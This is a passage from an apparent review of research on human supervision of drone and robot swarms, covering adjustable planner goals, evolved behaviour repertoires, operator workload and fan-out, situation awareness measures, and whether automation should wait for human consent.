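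Conformance could also change over time. Westin and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a new system should begin by matching each person closely. Once people trusted it, the system could gradually move towards better solutions and so train them to work differently. This would gain the acceptance that conformance brings without entrenching old habits. It also carries the risk, which the thesis warns about, that people might keep accepting advice because of trust they formed when the system was only repeating their own solutions. Nobody in these studies used the adviser for long enough to show which would happen.

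The MAHALO results suggest a simpler compromise. Westin and colleagues propose that air traffic controllers adjust a few settings, beginning with the separation distance, while the software optimises everything else. The system would then need one number from each controller instead of a model of their whole style, and it would not have to infer that number from a handful of inconsistent solutions.

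## Letting supervisors change the goals or choose among evolved behaviours

An air traffic controller who sets the separation distance and leaves the rest to the software is adjusting the optimiser's goal. Engineers have given supervisors of drones and robot swarms similar controls. Some controls let supervisors reweight the objective function during a mission, some let them choose from ready-made behaviours, and others let them set a swarm's formation or territory. Researchers have also evolved strategies for using such controls, and people might later learn these strategies. Supervisors can use any of these controls without following the software's calculations, but they still have to know what the control will change.

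### How fixed weights become brittle

When a planner has several goals, engineers usually give each goal a weight and add up the results. In an invented example, a team of drones has to search an area and keep track of the targets it finds. The planner scores each plan by

$$F = w_c C + w_t T$$

where $C$ is the share of the unsearched area that the plan covers, $T$ is the share of known targets that it tracks, and $w_c$ and $w_t$ are the weights. With $w_c$ at 1, two plans score as follows.

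| Plan | Coverage | Tracking | Total, $w_t$ = 0.05 | Total, $w_t$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 0.815 | 1.10 |
| B | 40% | 90% | 0.445 | 1.30 |

The planner chooses plan A when tracking has a weight of 0.05 and plan B when it has a weight of 1. The ranking reverses at a weight of two thirds, although neither plan has changed.

Suppose the engineers chose 0.05 because the mission was mainly a search, and the commander then orders the team not to lose any targets. A planner with fixed weights will keep recommending plan A. Clare, Cummings and colleagues call such planners brittle because the planners consider only what their designers could measure and thought important in advance (*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, 2012).

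A supervisor who can raise $w_t$ can fix this problem. But if smoke has made part of the area dangerous and the formula has no term for danger, changing the two weights will not help. The supervisor would have to reject the plan or give the drones a different task.

### Changing the weights during a mission

Clare and colleagues tested adjustable weights with 30 people. Most were students, and only one had military experience. Each person supervised two unarmed aircraft, an armed aircraft and a boat, all simulated. The vehicles had to find and track ten moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. Software assigned tasks to the vehicles and proposed schedules. The supervisor identified targets, added search areas, accepted or changed the schedules, and approved every missile launch.

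There were five adjustable goals: covering new area, carrying out the supervisor's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Each participant used one of three versions of the software:

- The objective function was fixed.
- The supervisor could select one goal at a time.
- The supervisor could select any combination of goals, which then counted equally.

A selected goal had a weight of 1, and an unselected goal had a weight of 0.05. Destroying hostile targets, however, had a weight of 0 unless selected, so that the software would not plan an attack without permission. The researchers offered only the choice to select a goal or not, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

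In the invented example, this simplification would rule out some good compromises. A plan C that covered 65% of the area and tracked 60% of the targets would have the highest total for any $w_t$ between 0.5 and about 0.83, so a supervisor who could choose only 0.05 or 1 would never get it.

Each participant completed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed instructions and one in which the instructions changed every five minutes, from searching for new targets without attacking any to destroying every hostile target.

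Overall performance did not differ significantly between the three versions in area searched, targets found, time spent tracking or hostile targets destroyed, but there were some differences in situation awareness. Messages during the mission revealed whether certain unidentified targets were hostile, and people with adjustable goals updated these targets more accurately than people with the fixed function. People who could combine goals also answered questions about the mission more accurately than those limited to one goal. Their advantage over people with the fixed function fell just short of statistical significance.

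Adjusting the goals did not measurably increase workload. The three groups spent similar proportions of the mission busy and gave similar ratings of how busy they felt. In the mission with changing instructions, people who could combine goals answered two questions faster than people with the fixed function, which may mean they had attention to spare, but they were no faster at creating search areas on request. Clare's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), suggests that adjustable goals could save supervisors some of the mental steps in judging a plan, though the mixed workload results give this only limited support.

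People limited to one goal at a time found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the only priority. However, three of the ten destroyed a target while attacks were forbidden, which nobody in the other groups did. The single-goal group also changed goals an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for people who could combine goals. Clare and colleagues think this switching made mistakes more likely, though they acknowledge that inexperience, poor training or the design of the system could also explain the violations.

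People who could combine goals rated their own performance and confidence highest, even though they did not perform better overall. They were no more satisfied with the software's plans than the other groups were. One of them wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The statistical tests counted each person's two missions as separate observations, so these differences in ratings are less certain than they appear.

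Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six people planned drone missions in advance. Participants trusted the software's solutions more when they could adjust the weights, and they gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control. But the best plans, judged by the two goals in the instructions, came from a version without adjustable weights. Participants also considered risk and other factors that the instructions did not emphasise, so plans that scored worse on the researchers' objective function may have met the participants' own goals better.

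Supervisors can also trust the software too much. In a later experiment with the same kind of system, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) found that people who often played video games tended to do this. Gamers primed to trust the software less performed 10% better than gamers primed to trust it more. A control that makes supervisors more confident will not necessarily help them.

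Supervisors need to know what each adjustable goal makes the vehicles do in order to use it well. In the 2012 experiment, giving priority to "area coverage" made the vehicles ignore search areas that the supervisor had drawn and stop actively tracking known targets. A supervisor would be unlikely to guess this from the name. Supervisors may also have to choose within seconds, whereas the experts who used AlphaEvolve had months to refine their goals.

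### When human guidance helped a decentralised planner

Supervisors can also influence a plan without changing the objective function, by adding tasks or asking for a different schedule. Cummings, How and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, using an earlier version of the same simulation in which the weights were fixed.

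The vehicles divided the work among themselves using a decentralised planner. Each vehicle bid for tasks according to how much they would improve its own plan, and each task went to the highest bidder. A vehicle with spare time searched where it was most likely to find new targets, but it planned only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grows exponentially with the length of the route. It could overlook a promising area further away. A supervisor looking at the whole map could notice that area and add a search task there.

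The experiment had 31 participants, who each completed three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to review a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session. The analysis covers only the nine participants who followed these prompts as instructed. They changed about 30% of the proposed schedules. For comparison, one person completed 27 sessions, accepting every schedule and adding no search tasks.

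| Measure | Nine active supervisors compared with the one who accepted everything |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

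People helped decide where to look next, which the planner was badly equipped to do. They had little to add to tracking, which depends on rapid calculations and which the planner already did well. The nine people were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies found that performance can drop.

The gain of up to 50% is a poor guide to what an ordinary supervisor would achieve, because it comes from nine participants who performed significantly better than the other 22. A comparison that included all 31 would have better shown whether human guidance helps on average. Cummings and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that people who refuse to work with the software can reduce the system's performance and increase their own workload.

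Supervisors can also ask for new schedules too often. When the single supervisor accepted everything, the vehicles searched more area as the time between schedules increased, probably because they search in their spare time and have more of it when new tasks arrive less often. Even with the nine active supervisors, the vehicles searched less area when prompts came every 30 seconds than when they came every 120 seconds. Supervisors therefore need to know that the planner looks only a short distance ahead and that frequent replanning can leave less time for searching.

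### Choosing from a grid of behaviours

A planner can produce a new schedule within seconds when its goals change, but evolving a new swarm behaviour takes much longer. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), a single search took about 16 hours on a computing cluster. Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues therefore evolved a repertoire, a large collection of behaviours from which a supervisor could choose during a mission.

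Their simulated drones had to do three jobs at once: survey an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter. The jobs conflict, because drones have to keep moving to survey an area but provide better network coverage if they stay a fixed distance apart. The researchers wanted a range of compromises so that a supervisor could choose one to suit the situation.

Each drone's controller calculates pushes and pulls from eight sources: its six nearest neighbours, the least visited square nearby and the estimated position of the transmitter. A set of 32 numbers determines how strong each force is and how it varies with distance. A drone could store more than 8,000 of these controllers in one megabyte.

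The search used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which fills a grid with the best controller of each kind that it can find. Here the grid had 10 levels for surveying, 100 for network coverage and 10 for the spread of the location estimates, or 10,000 cells in all.

1. The computer creates 200 random controllers and tests each one in simulation, averaging the results over five runs.
2. The three measurements determine which cell a controller belongs in.
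3. If the cell is empty, the controller goes in. If another controller is already there, the one with the higher fitness stays.
4. The computer picks controllers at random from the grid, makes a small random change to one number in each, and tests the new versions in the same way.
5. It repeats this for 200 rounds, testing 40,000 controllers in total.

Suppose one cell contains a controller with a fitness of 0.10. A mutated version with similar measurements and a fitness of 0.12 would replace it. Another version with a fitness of 0.05 but much better surveying would belong in a different cell, and would survive if that cell was empty. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm that compared only fitness would probably discard it. Keeping it gives the supervisor another option, and mutating it may produce more.

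"Best" has an unusual meaning in this grid. The fitness function was

$$f = \frac{1}{\lVert \mathbf{t} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{k} \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are lists of the numbers that set the strength of the forces. Weaker forces give a higher fitness, because they should produce gentler movements and use less battery power. The controller in each cell is therefore the one with the weakest forces for that combination of results, and is not necessarily the best at any of the three jobs. A supervisor who wants better surveying has to choose a different cell.

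On average, the search filled about 2,000 of the 10,000 cells. Engebraaten and colleagues selected 16 contrasting behaviours and tested switching between them while the swarm was flying. The drones rearranged themselves and settled into the new behaviour, but sometimes did one of their jobs less well in the short term.

Many of the apparent choices disappeared when the researchers tested the controllers again. Simulation results vary by chance, and MAP-Elites does not normally retest controllers, so a few lucky runs can put a controller in the wrong cell and leave it there. In one repertoire evolved with five runs per controller, only 724 of 1,957 cells were still filled after each controller was run 100 more times. When the search used a single run per controller, the number fell from 2,937 to 700. Controllers at the edges of the grid were often there because of unusually good results, and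 the researchers had deliberately picked their 16 examples from the edges. A supervisor who chose one of these extreme behaviours would often get a more ordinary one.

The measurements can mislead in other ways. In earlier work, the team measured surveying by the average number of visits to each square, and drones scored well by going back and forth between two squares. Switching to the median prevented this. For the transmitter, the team measured how closely the location estimates agreed, but estimates can agree and still be wrong. A supervisor who chose a behaviour for its consistent estimates might send people to the wrong place.

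To use such a grid, a supervisor has to understand what the three measurements leave out and how far a behaviour may fall short of its stated results. They also need to know that an empty cell does not prove a combination is impossible, since the search may have missed it. Engebraaten and colleagues describe the grid as an intuitive way to see the available compromises, but they did not test it with supervisors.

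The controllers in a grid can also be readable. In *A Quality-Diversity Approach to Evolving a Repertoire of Diverse Behaviour-Trees*, Montague, Hart and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve behaviour trees for robot swarms. In their two-level controllers, another evolved tree chose among the behaviours. A computer can test thousands of combinations of similar options, but a person may find so many options harder to use.

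### Steering a leader or marking out a territory

Supervisors can also shape a swarm's behaviour as it flies. Saffre and colleagues (2021) distinguish direct control, where a person pilots one or a few drones and the rest arrange themselves around those, from indirect control, where a person sets a goal for the whole swarm.

They simulated direct control with 37 drones, including a leader that a person could pilot. Each of the other 36 responded to the leader and to its own two nearest neighbours, moving towards any of the three that was further away than a set distance and away from any that was closer. An earlier version of the rule did not always include the leader, and some drones formed separate groups. The supervisor could also change the separation distance, speed and acceleration of the whole swarm.

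With a low speed and high acceleration, the drones settled into a regular pattern of three rings around the leader, which suits covering an area evenly. With a high speed and low acceleration, they kept circling and were much less predictable, which might suit scouting around a vehicle they were escorting. The supervisor could switch between these patterns with a few sliders, without giving any drone a route.

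The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations at each of three acceleration settings, with a target separation of 50 metres. The results at 10 and 15 m/s² were similar, with clear rings. At 5 m/s², the two outer rings blurred into a cloud about 80 to 160 metres from the leader. Lower acceleration made the formation less steady, as it had with the two drones that overshot their target distance.

Saffre and colleagues illustrate indirect control with long-term surveillance, such as patrolling a border. The supervisor paints the area to watch on a digital map. The software maintains a virtual signal that builds up in places the drones have not visited recently and disappears when a drone flies over. Each departing drone heads towards places where the signal is strong, so the drones share out the work with little direct communication. The supervisor can remove an area from the patrol by deleting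 its signal, or attract drones to one place by adding a lot of signal there.

In the demonstration, a supervisor extended the territory of a swarm of six drones to the north-east and added a base there, but no more drones. The six drones then had more ground to cover, so on average they would leave each place unobserved for longer, although the change looks easy on the map. A supervisor therefore needs to know roughly how much area the swarm can cover and how often. The paper gives no performance figures for indirect control, so it does not show which method works better.

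The researchers recommend direct control for short manoeuvres and indirect control for longer missions, and see the two as complementary. They warn that people may struggle to follow what the swarm is doing under indirect control, and that switching between methods needs careful design. Hybrid control performed poorly in Bjurling and colleagues' sea searches, which supports this warning, although steering a leader differs from directing each drone separately.

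The researchers expect supervisors to rely on an intuitive understanding of how simple rules produce group behaviour, like a craftsman's knowledge of tools. The researchers gained their own understanding through repeated simulations. Supervisors would need similar practice, or a display that simulated the effect of a change before they made it.

### Evolving a strategy for the supervisor

Hogg and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, rather than people, to discover how to guide a swarm. A behaviour tree took the supervisor's place, watching the swarm and issuing commands. The University of Bristol's *Elliot Hogg*, a page about the lead researcher's doctoral project, explains that trials with people take a lot of time and organisation. A computer can test thousands of strategies quickly. Because the trees were readable, the researchers hoped that people could later learn the best strategies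 from them.

The simulated swarm of ten robots, moving at 0.5 metres per second, had to find objectives in an area 40 metres square. The 15 scenarios combined three maps, one open and two divided by walls, with five arrangements of objectives. The evolved supervisor received only the swarm's average position and the average distance between robots. It could command the robots to spread out or move in one of eight compass directions, and the robots avoided obstacles by themselves.

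Each objective was worth

$$0.95^{\,t/d}$$

where $t$ is the time step at which the swarm found it and $d$ is its distance from the starting point in metres. An objective 20 metres away was therefore worth 0.77 at step 100 but only 0.36 at step 400. The fitness was the total value of the objectives found divided by the number available, averaged over five attempts. The algorithm evolved 100 trees at a time, with no more than 35 nodes each.

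The evolved supervisors outperformed a swarm that simply spread out without supervision. In one of the walled maps, the best tree for one arrangement of objectives produced four commands:

1. Go west until the swarm's average position is more than 2 metres north of the map's centre. This happens when some of the robots turn into the upper corridor.
2. Go east until the average position is more than 14 metres east of the centre. The robots explore the upper and middle corridors at the same time.
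3. Go south until the average distance between robots is no more than 15 metres.
4. Go west along the lower corridor.

Splitting the swarm between two corridors was quicker than exploring them in turn. Hogg and colleagues consider this a useful idea that people might not have thought of. An animation of the tree made it easy to see which condition triggered each command.

The same strategy failed on the open map. With no wall to turn some of the robots north, the swarm's average position never satisfied the first condition, so the supervisor never sent the second command. Another tree, evolved on the same walled map, changed the swarm's direction as soon as it reached each side of the area, with no other condition. It worked well on the open map and the map it had evolved for, and only slightly less well on the other walled map.

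Part of the advantage over the unsupervised swarm came from evolving each tree with the objectives in fixed places. The tree could adapt to those locations even though it could not detect the objectives. When they were in the corners of the open map, for example, the evolved supervisor sent the swarm directly there. A person directing a real search may not have this information. It would be fairer to move the objectives between attempts, so that only a good general search strategy could succeed.

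Hogg and colleagues suggest that supervisors could start with an evolved strategy and adjust it, and in their 2021 workshop version they also present training as a potential benefit. The experiments did not include training anyone to use the strategies. A person would first have to translate the conditions into something visible on a screen, such as some robots turning into the upper corridor, and would also need to know why each condition is there. A trainee who had memorised only the four commands would leave the swarm waiting at the western wall of the open map.

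## Workload, attention and the timing of intervention

A supervisor can understand a controller and still find its behaviour intolerable, meaning that they cannot let it run without being overloaded or driven to override it. A drone can be intolerable because it requires a decision every 20 seconds, or none for an hour. When plans change often, the supervisor has to judge each one from scratch. While a swarm is still rearranging itself, the supervisor has few clues about whether to intervene.

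### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. A simple estimate, first proposed for ground robots, is

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

where $NT$ is the neglect time, for which a robot can work acceptably without attention, and $IT$ is the interaction time, which the supervisor then needs to put it right. If a drone can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can handle five drones.

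This assumes that the supervisor turns to each drone as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, where the "controller" is a person, added the time $WT$ that a drone spends waiting:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each drone in the example waits two minutes, the fan-out drops from five to three. A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem.

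To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy targets at set times. Nine participants were military officers or officer trainees, but none had operated drones in the field. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events, such as a new threat or a system failure, and one with 13. Three people used each version of the software:

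- A table listed the targets and times.
- A coloured timeline presented the same information.
- The timeline also marked busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them.
- The timeline came with automatic arming and firing, and the supervisor had 30 seconds to veto each action.

People's failure to notice a problem accounted for 63% of the time drones spent waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including the delays reduced the estimated fan-out in the busier session by between 36% and 67%. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for automatic firing, so even people with little routine work to do left drones waiting.

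These estimates are rough. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could manage the predicted number. Cummings and Mitchell also had to infer what people had noticed. They counted a delay as a failure to notice if a drone needed help and the supervisor was taking no action, so they could have counted someone silently working out a solution as unaware.

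*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a second paper on the experiment, by Cummings and Mitchell, describes how two people coped with overload. One concentrated on two drones at a time, missed three targets and let one drone stray slightly into a dangerous area. The other tried to watch all four, missed six targets, routed a drone through a threat area and left another circling for nearly five minutes. Temporarily neglecting some drones worked better here, though two people are too few to establish a general rule.

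### Larger swarms and changes in their size

A supervisor cannot attend to the robots in a large swarm one at a time, because spending one minute on each of 100 robots would take an hour and 40 minutes. Commands to whole groups can remove this limit. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied military field exercises in which one person commanded a large mixed swarm of real robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but they still completed the missions. Short periods of overload may therefore be tolerable, at least for an experienced commander. This commander belonged to a team that had developed the system, so a newcomer might have coped less well.

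The size of a swarm can also change during a mission as robots fail or join. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in swarm size affect workload, using 34 online participants. Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated swarm in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The first study, with 16 people, used swarms of 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips. The second, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16.

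When the swarm had grown slightly since the previous clip, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had already been that size. When the swarm had shrunk slightly, they rated their workload the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues conclude that gradual increases help people adjust, while the effort of watching a larger swarm carries over after a small reduction. But people may have just kept each rating close to their previous one, which would produce the same pattern.

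Larger changes affected accuracy more. When the number changed by eight or more, participants were less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases, but the differences in rated workload faded. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, and they treat the result as support, although the workload ratings moved in the opposite direction. They attribute the result to a mental reset and suggest using large changes deliberately to clear lingering workload. The paper reports no significance tests, and several participants described large increases as stressful, so this advice needs testing before anyone applies it to a real mission.

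The task was also much simpler than supervision. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can usually report a missing drone, but a supervisor has to decide what the remaining drones should do.

### Measuring what supervisors know

Two common ways to measure situation awareness are to test people's knowledge and to ask how aware they feel. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, used both as part of a framework with four steps:

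1. Choose a task and list what the supervisor needs to notice, understand and predict.
2. Write questions that test this knowledge.
3. Design a display that provides the necessary information.
4. Have people use it, and compare their answers with their performance.

In their test, 31 people helped 20 simulated robots search for a target. They used a tablet to mark hazardous areas and push nearby robots in a chosen direction. Each person completed six five-minute tasks, three types of hazard twice each. The software paused twice per task, hid the screen and asked 14 questions, for example about where the robots were or how many would soon enter danger. Afterwards, participants rated their own awareness. The standard formula for these ratings is

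$$\text{self-rated awareness} = U - (D - S)$$

where $U$ is how well people feel they understand the situation, $D$ is the demand on their attention and $S$ is the attention they have available.

The researchers measured performance by the distance between the target and the centre of the group of working robots. In the second round of tasks, people who answered more questions correctly tended to get the robots closer to the target, with a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance. The correlation was −0.64 for noticing, −0.60 for predicting and −0.32 for understanding. Self-rated awareness had no significant correlation with performance.

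People's self-ratings correlated negatively with their test scores (−0.51). By the formula above, this means that people who knew more about the situation tended to feel less aware of it. Wattearachchi and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as agreement between the two measures. Unless the sign is a mistake, a supervisor's confidence would have been a poor guide to what they knew.

The link between test scores and performance is also less certain than it looks. The researchers concentrated on the second round partly because it contained more significant correlations, and choosing data this way favours strong results. Robots gathered near the target may also be easier to keep track of, so good performance could have improved awareness, rather than awareness improving performance. The framework is still useful because it tests knowledge during the task, when a supervisor would have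 to use it.

### Whether to wait for consent

In 2021, Saffre and colleagues preferred management by exception, based on Cummings and Mitchell's 2008 paper. They later preferred management by consent, in *The Why and How of Polymorphic Artificial Autonomous Swarms*, based on a review that relied on an older experiment. The original experiments provide weaker evidence for either preference than these citations suggest.

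The 2008 experiment did not test management by consent. The closest version offered scheduling suggestions, but it did not carry out approved attacks automatically, so supervisors had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. The only version that used management by exception fired automatically unless the supervisor vetoed it. That version reduced the estimated fan-out least, which may be why Saffre and colleagues cited the paper in favour of management by exception.

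Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, scored each session out of 1,000 points, with penalties for mistakes such as destroying the wrong target. In the busier session, people with automatic firing scored significantly higher than those with scheduling suggestions, but not significantly higher than those with the plain table or timeline. In the quieter session, scores did not differ significantly between versions. The case for management by exception therefore comes from a comparison, under heavy workload, with scheduling suggestions, which themselves created extra work.

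The evidence for consent comes from an experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), in which people supervising up to four simulated drones did best when the software waited for their approval. According to Cummings and Mitchell's second paper, a follow-up experiment in 2004 found no difference. The Shannon experiment with air traffic controllers also found no difference, though it compared only how people responded to advice. These results don't show which arrangement is better for a large swarm.

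Management by exception can save time when routine actions arrive faster than a person can approve them, but it makes mistakes easier to miss. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by chat message. Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones. Participants with automatic firing made more of these mistakes than those with the timeline or the suggestions, even though they tended to be best at answering questions about the current situation.

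Cummings and Mitchell attribute these mistakes to automation bias. But people with the plain table, who had to fire the weapons themselves, also made more mistakes than the two middle groups, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore a reason to worry about automation bias under management by exception, but it does not show that the bias caused the mistakes.

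The stakes also matter. Suppose a proposed action is wrong with probability $e$, and a supervisor overlooks the mistake with probability $m_E$ under management by exception and $m_C$ under management by consent. If the mistake costs $L$, waiting for approval is worthwhile when

$$e(m_E - m_C)L > D$$

where $D$ is the average cost of the delay and of the effort of approving an action. In an invented example, one action in 100 is wrong, and people overlook 40% of mistakes when they can veto and 10% when they must approve. Requiring approval then prevents three wrong actions in every 1,000. If a wrong attack costs 1,000 units and each approval costs 1, approval saves 3 units per action and is worth requiring. If the only risk is an unnecessary photograph costing 10 units, it saves just 0.03 units and the software should go ahead.

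Cummings and Mitchell similarly consider management by exception unsuitable for releasing weapons but potentially suitable for reconnaissance. The calculation assumes that people examine what they approve. People who receive too many requests may approve them without looking, and $m_C$ could rise until consent offers little protection.

### When to leave a swarm alone

The fan-out formula assumes that a neglected robot will eventually need help. A swarm may instead improve for a while if the supervisor leaves it alone, because the robots need time to respond to one another. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) called this neglect benevolence in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. A supervisor who intervenes before the swarm has settled may undo progress that isn't yet visible.

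In an invented example, six drones are flying in a line and the supervisor wants them all to turn 30 degrees to the right. The supervisor commands only the leader, and each other drone copies the heading of the one in front of it five seconds later. If the supervisor waits, all six will be on the new course after 25 seconds.

After 10 seconds, only three drones have turned, so the average turn is 15 degrees. A supervisor who looks only at this average may think the command was too weak and tell the leader to turn another 30 degrees. By 20 seconds the average is 40 degrees, which is too much, so the supervisor tells the leader to turn back 30 degrees. Both corrections then have to pass down the line.

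| Time since first command | Average turn if the supervisor waits | Average turn with the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15° | 15° |
| 20 s | 25° | 40° |
| 25 s | 30°, finished | 40° |
| 35 s | 30° | 40° |
| 45 s | 30° | 30°, finished |

The figures at 10 and 20 seconds are from just before each correction. Both corrections seemed reasonable based on the average, but together they delayed the result by 20 seconds. A display that showed the turn passing from drone to drone would have given the supervisor a reason to wait.

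A correct command can also come too early. If drones have to bunch together before flying through a gap, ordering them forward while they are still spread out may split the swarm by leaving some stuck behind the wall. Hogg and colleagues' evolved supervisor avoided a similar problem by responding to the state of the swarm instead of waiting a fixed time.

Waiting is the wrong choice if the original command was a mistake or the drones are heading for a collision. To tell a slow response from a failure, supervisors need to know how long the swarm normally takes to settle and what progress should look like in the meantime.

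### Displays that create more work

The version of Cummings and Mitchell's software that suggested schedule changes was meant to reduce workload, but supervisors performed worst with it in the busier session. It highlighted periods up to 15 minutes ahead when several drones would need attention at once. Supervisors could ask headquarters to postpone an attack, and early requests were more likely to succeed. But resolving one clash could create another, and predictions for 10 or 15 minutes ahead were much less certain than those for the next five.

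The display did not show this difference in certainty. Under pressure, participants treated distant clashes as if they were as likely as near ones, and kept trying to perfect the schedule while drones waited for help. Each suggestion was easy to understand, but together they drew attention away from more urgent problems. Only three people used this version, so their difficulties may not be typical.

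Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied displays for drone swarms with both inexperienced and expert drone operators. They warn that detailed explanations of what several drones are doing can overload people and leave them with a poorer understanding of the situation. An explanation that helps someone study one drone's decision may distract them when five other drones are also moving. A supervisor may need only a short alert at first, with the reasons available on request.

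In *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, Clark, Naiseh and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, which came out of a workshop with 11 professionals who design or operate unmanned vehicles. In their scenario, drones search for survivors after a hurricane. One person manages the drones' tasks, batteries and communications, while another examines the drones' findings and decides where to send rescuers. The drones report how uncertain their findings are, and either person can ask for more information. If communication fails, the drones fall back on behaviour that the supervisor set in advance.

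This division keeps much of the technical detail away from the person making rescue decisions, but it adds the task of coordinating between the two people. The workshop collected expert opinion and did not test whether the arrangement reduces workload.

Saffre and colleagues cite an experiment with a display based on ecological interface design, which shows the limits on what a system can do. During a swarm's mission, people used the display to resolve failures that no fixed procedure could have resolved. Showing what is possible may therefore be more useful than explaining every action separately.

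### Commanding a robot sheepdog

Another way to reduce workload is to let the supervisor give simple commands to a helper robot that works out the movements. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, based this approach on sheepdogs. Their method is meant for groups that nobody can command directly, such as flocks of birds near an airport. In their simulation, the animals stay near one another and move away from the helper.

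The supervisor has four commands: circle left, circle right, drive and stop. For the drive command, software draws the smallest outline without inward curves that contains the whole flock, finds its centre $\mathbf{C}$ and measures the distance $R$ to its furthest corner. It then sends the helper to

$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{C} - (R+d)\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ points from the centre of the flock towards the pen and $d$ is a safety margin. If $R$ is 10 metres and $d$ is 5 metres, the helper goes to a point 15 metres behind the centre, on the side away from the pen. The software keeps updating this point as the flock moves, so the supervisor doesn't have to steer.

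Yadav and colleagues tested the method with 24 people in virtual reality. Participants had 90 seconds to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen, using these commands or steering the helper with a joystick. They tried both methods with a flock that stayed close together and with one that easily broke up. On average, they penned about 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. Their average workload rating was also lower with the commands, at 9.66 compared with 11.87 on a 21-point scale.

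The commands improved performance with both flocks. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the commands also made people less sensitive to how closely the flock stayed together, but this effect was not statistically significant ($p = 0.133$). The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from having fewer decisions to make and how much from the software choosing better positions than the participants could.

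Although the commands worked better on average, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick. One said they liked to have control at all times. Fourteen suggested combining the two methods, for example when a flock had split. That could help in unusual situations, but Bjurling and colleagues found that mixed control made sea searches harder to manage. Letting people make small adjustments, such as changing how widely the helper circles, might give them enough control without making them steer by hand.

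### Including workload and timing in the objective function

An objective function that includes the burden on the supervisor could combine several measurable quantities, for example

$$J = V - a\max(0, B - 0.7) - bW - cK$$

where $V$ is the value of the plan, $B$ the share of time the supervisor is busy, $W$ the average number of minutes that drones wait for help and $K$ the number of plan changes. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ set how much each burden matters. The first penalty starts at the 70% threshold from earlier workload studies.

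With invented weights of $a = 100$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, two plans score as follows.

| Plan | Value | Time busy | Waiting | Plan changes | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 85% | 6 minutes | 10 | 74 |
| B | 94 | 60% | 2 minutes | 4 | 90 |

An optimiser that used only $V$ would choose plan A, but including the burden on the supervisor makes plan B the better choice. The formula would still favour a plan that left someone idle for hours. Engineers could add a penalty for too little activity, but the experiments with drones and swarms described here do not show where boredom starts to impair performance.

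Timing can enter the calculation too. If a supervisor gives the next command after $\tau$ seconds, the total time to finish is

$$T(\tau) = \tau + S(\tau)$$

where $S(\tau)$ is the time the swarm needs from that moment. The optimiser can simulate several values of $\tau$ and recommend the one with the smallest total. Waiting is worthwhile only if it shortens $S$ by more than the time spent waiting. This requires an accurate model of the swarm, and the supervisor must still be able to intervene immediately if something goes wrong.

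Models of the supervisor are harder to validate. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted fan-out into a model that predicts supervision failures in real time. Software could use such a model to delay routine requests when a supervisor is close to overload, instead of relying on an average for the whole mission. But a model that fits one task may fail on another. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, raising the number of unexpected events from seven to 13 substantially changed waiting times, and they caution against applying their results to other tasks.

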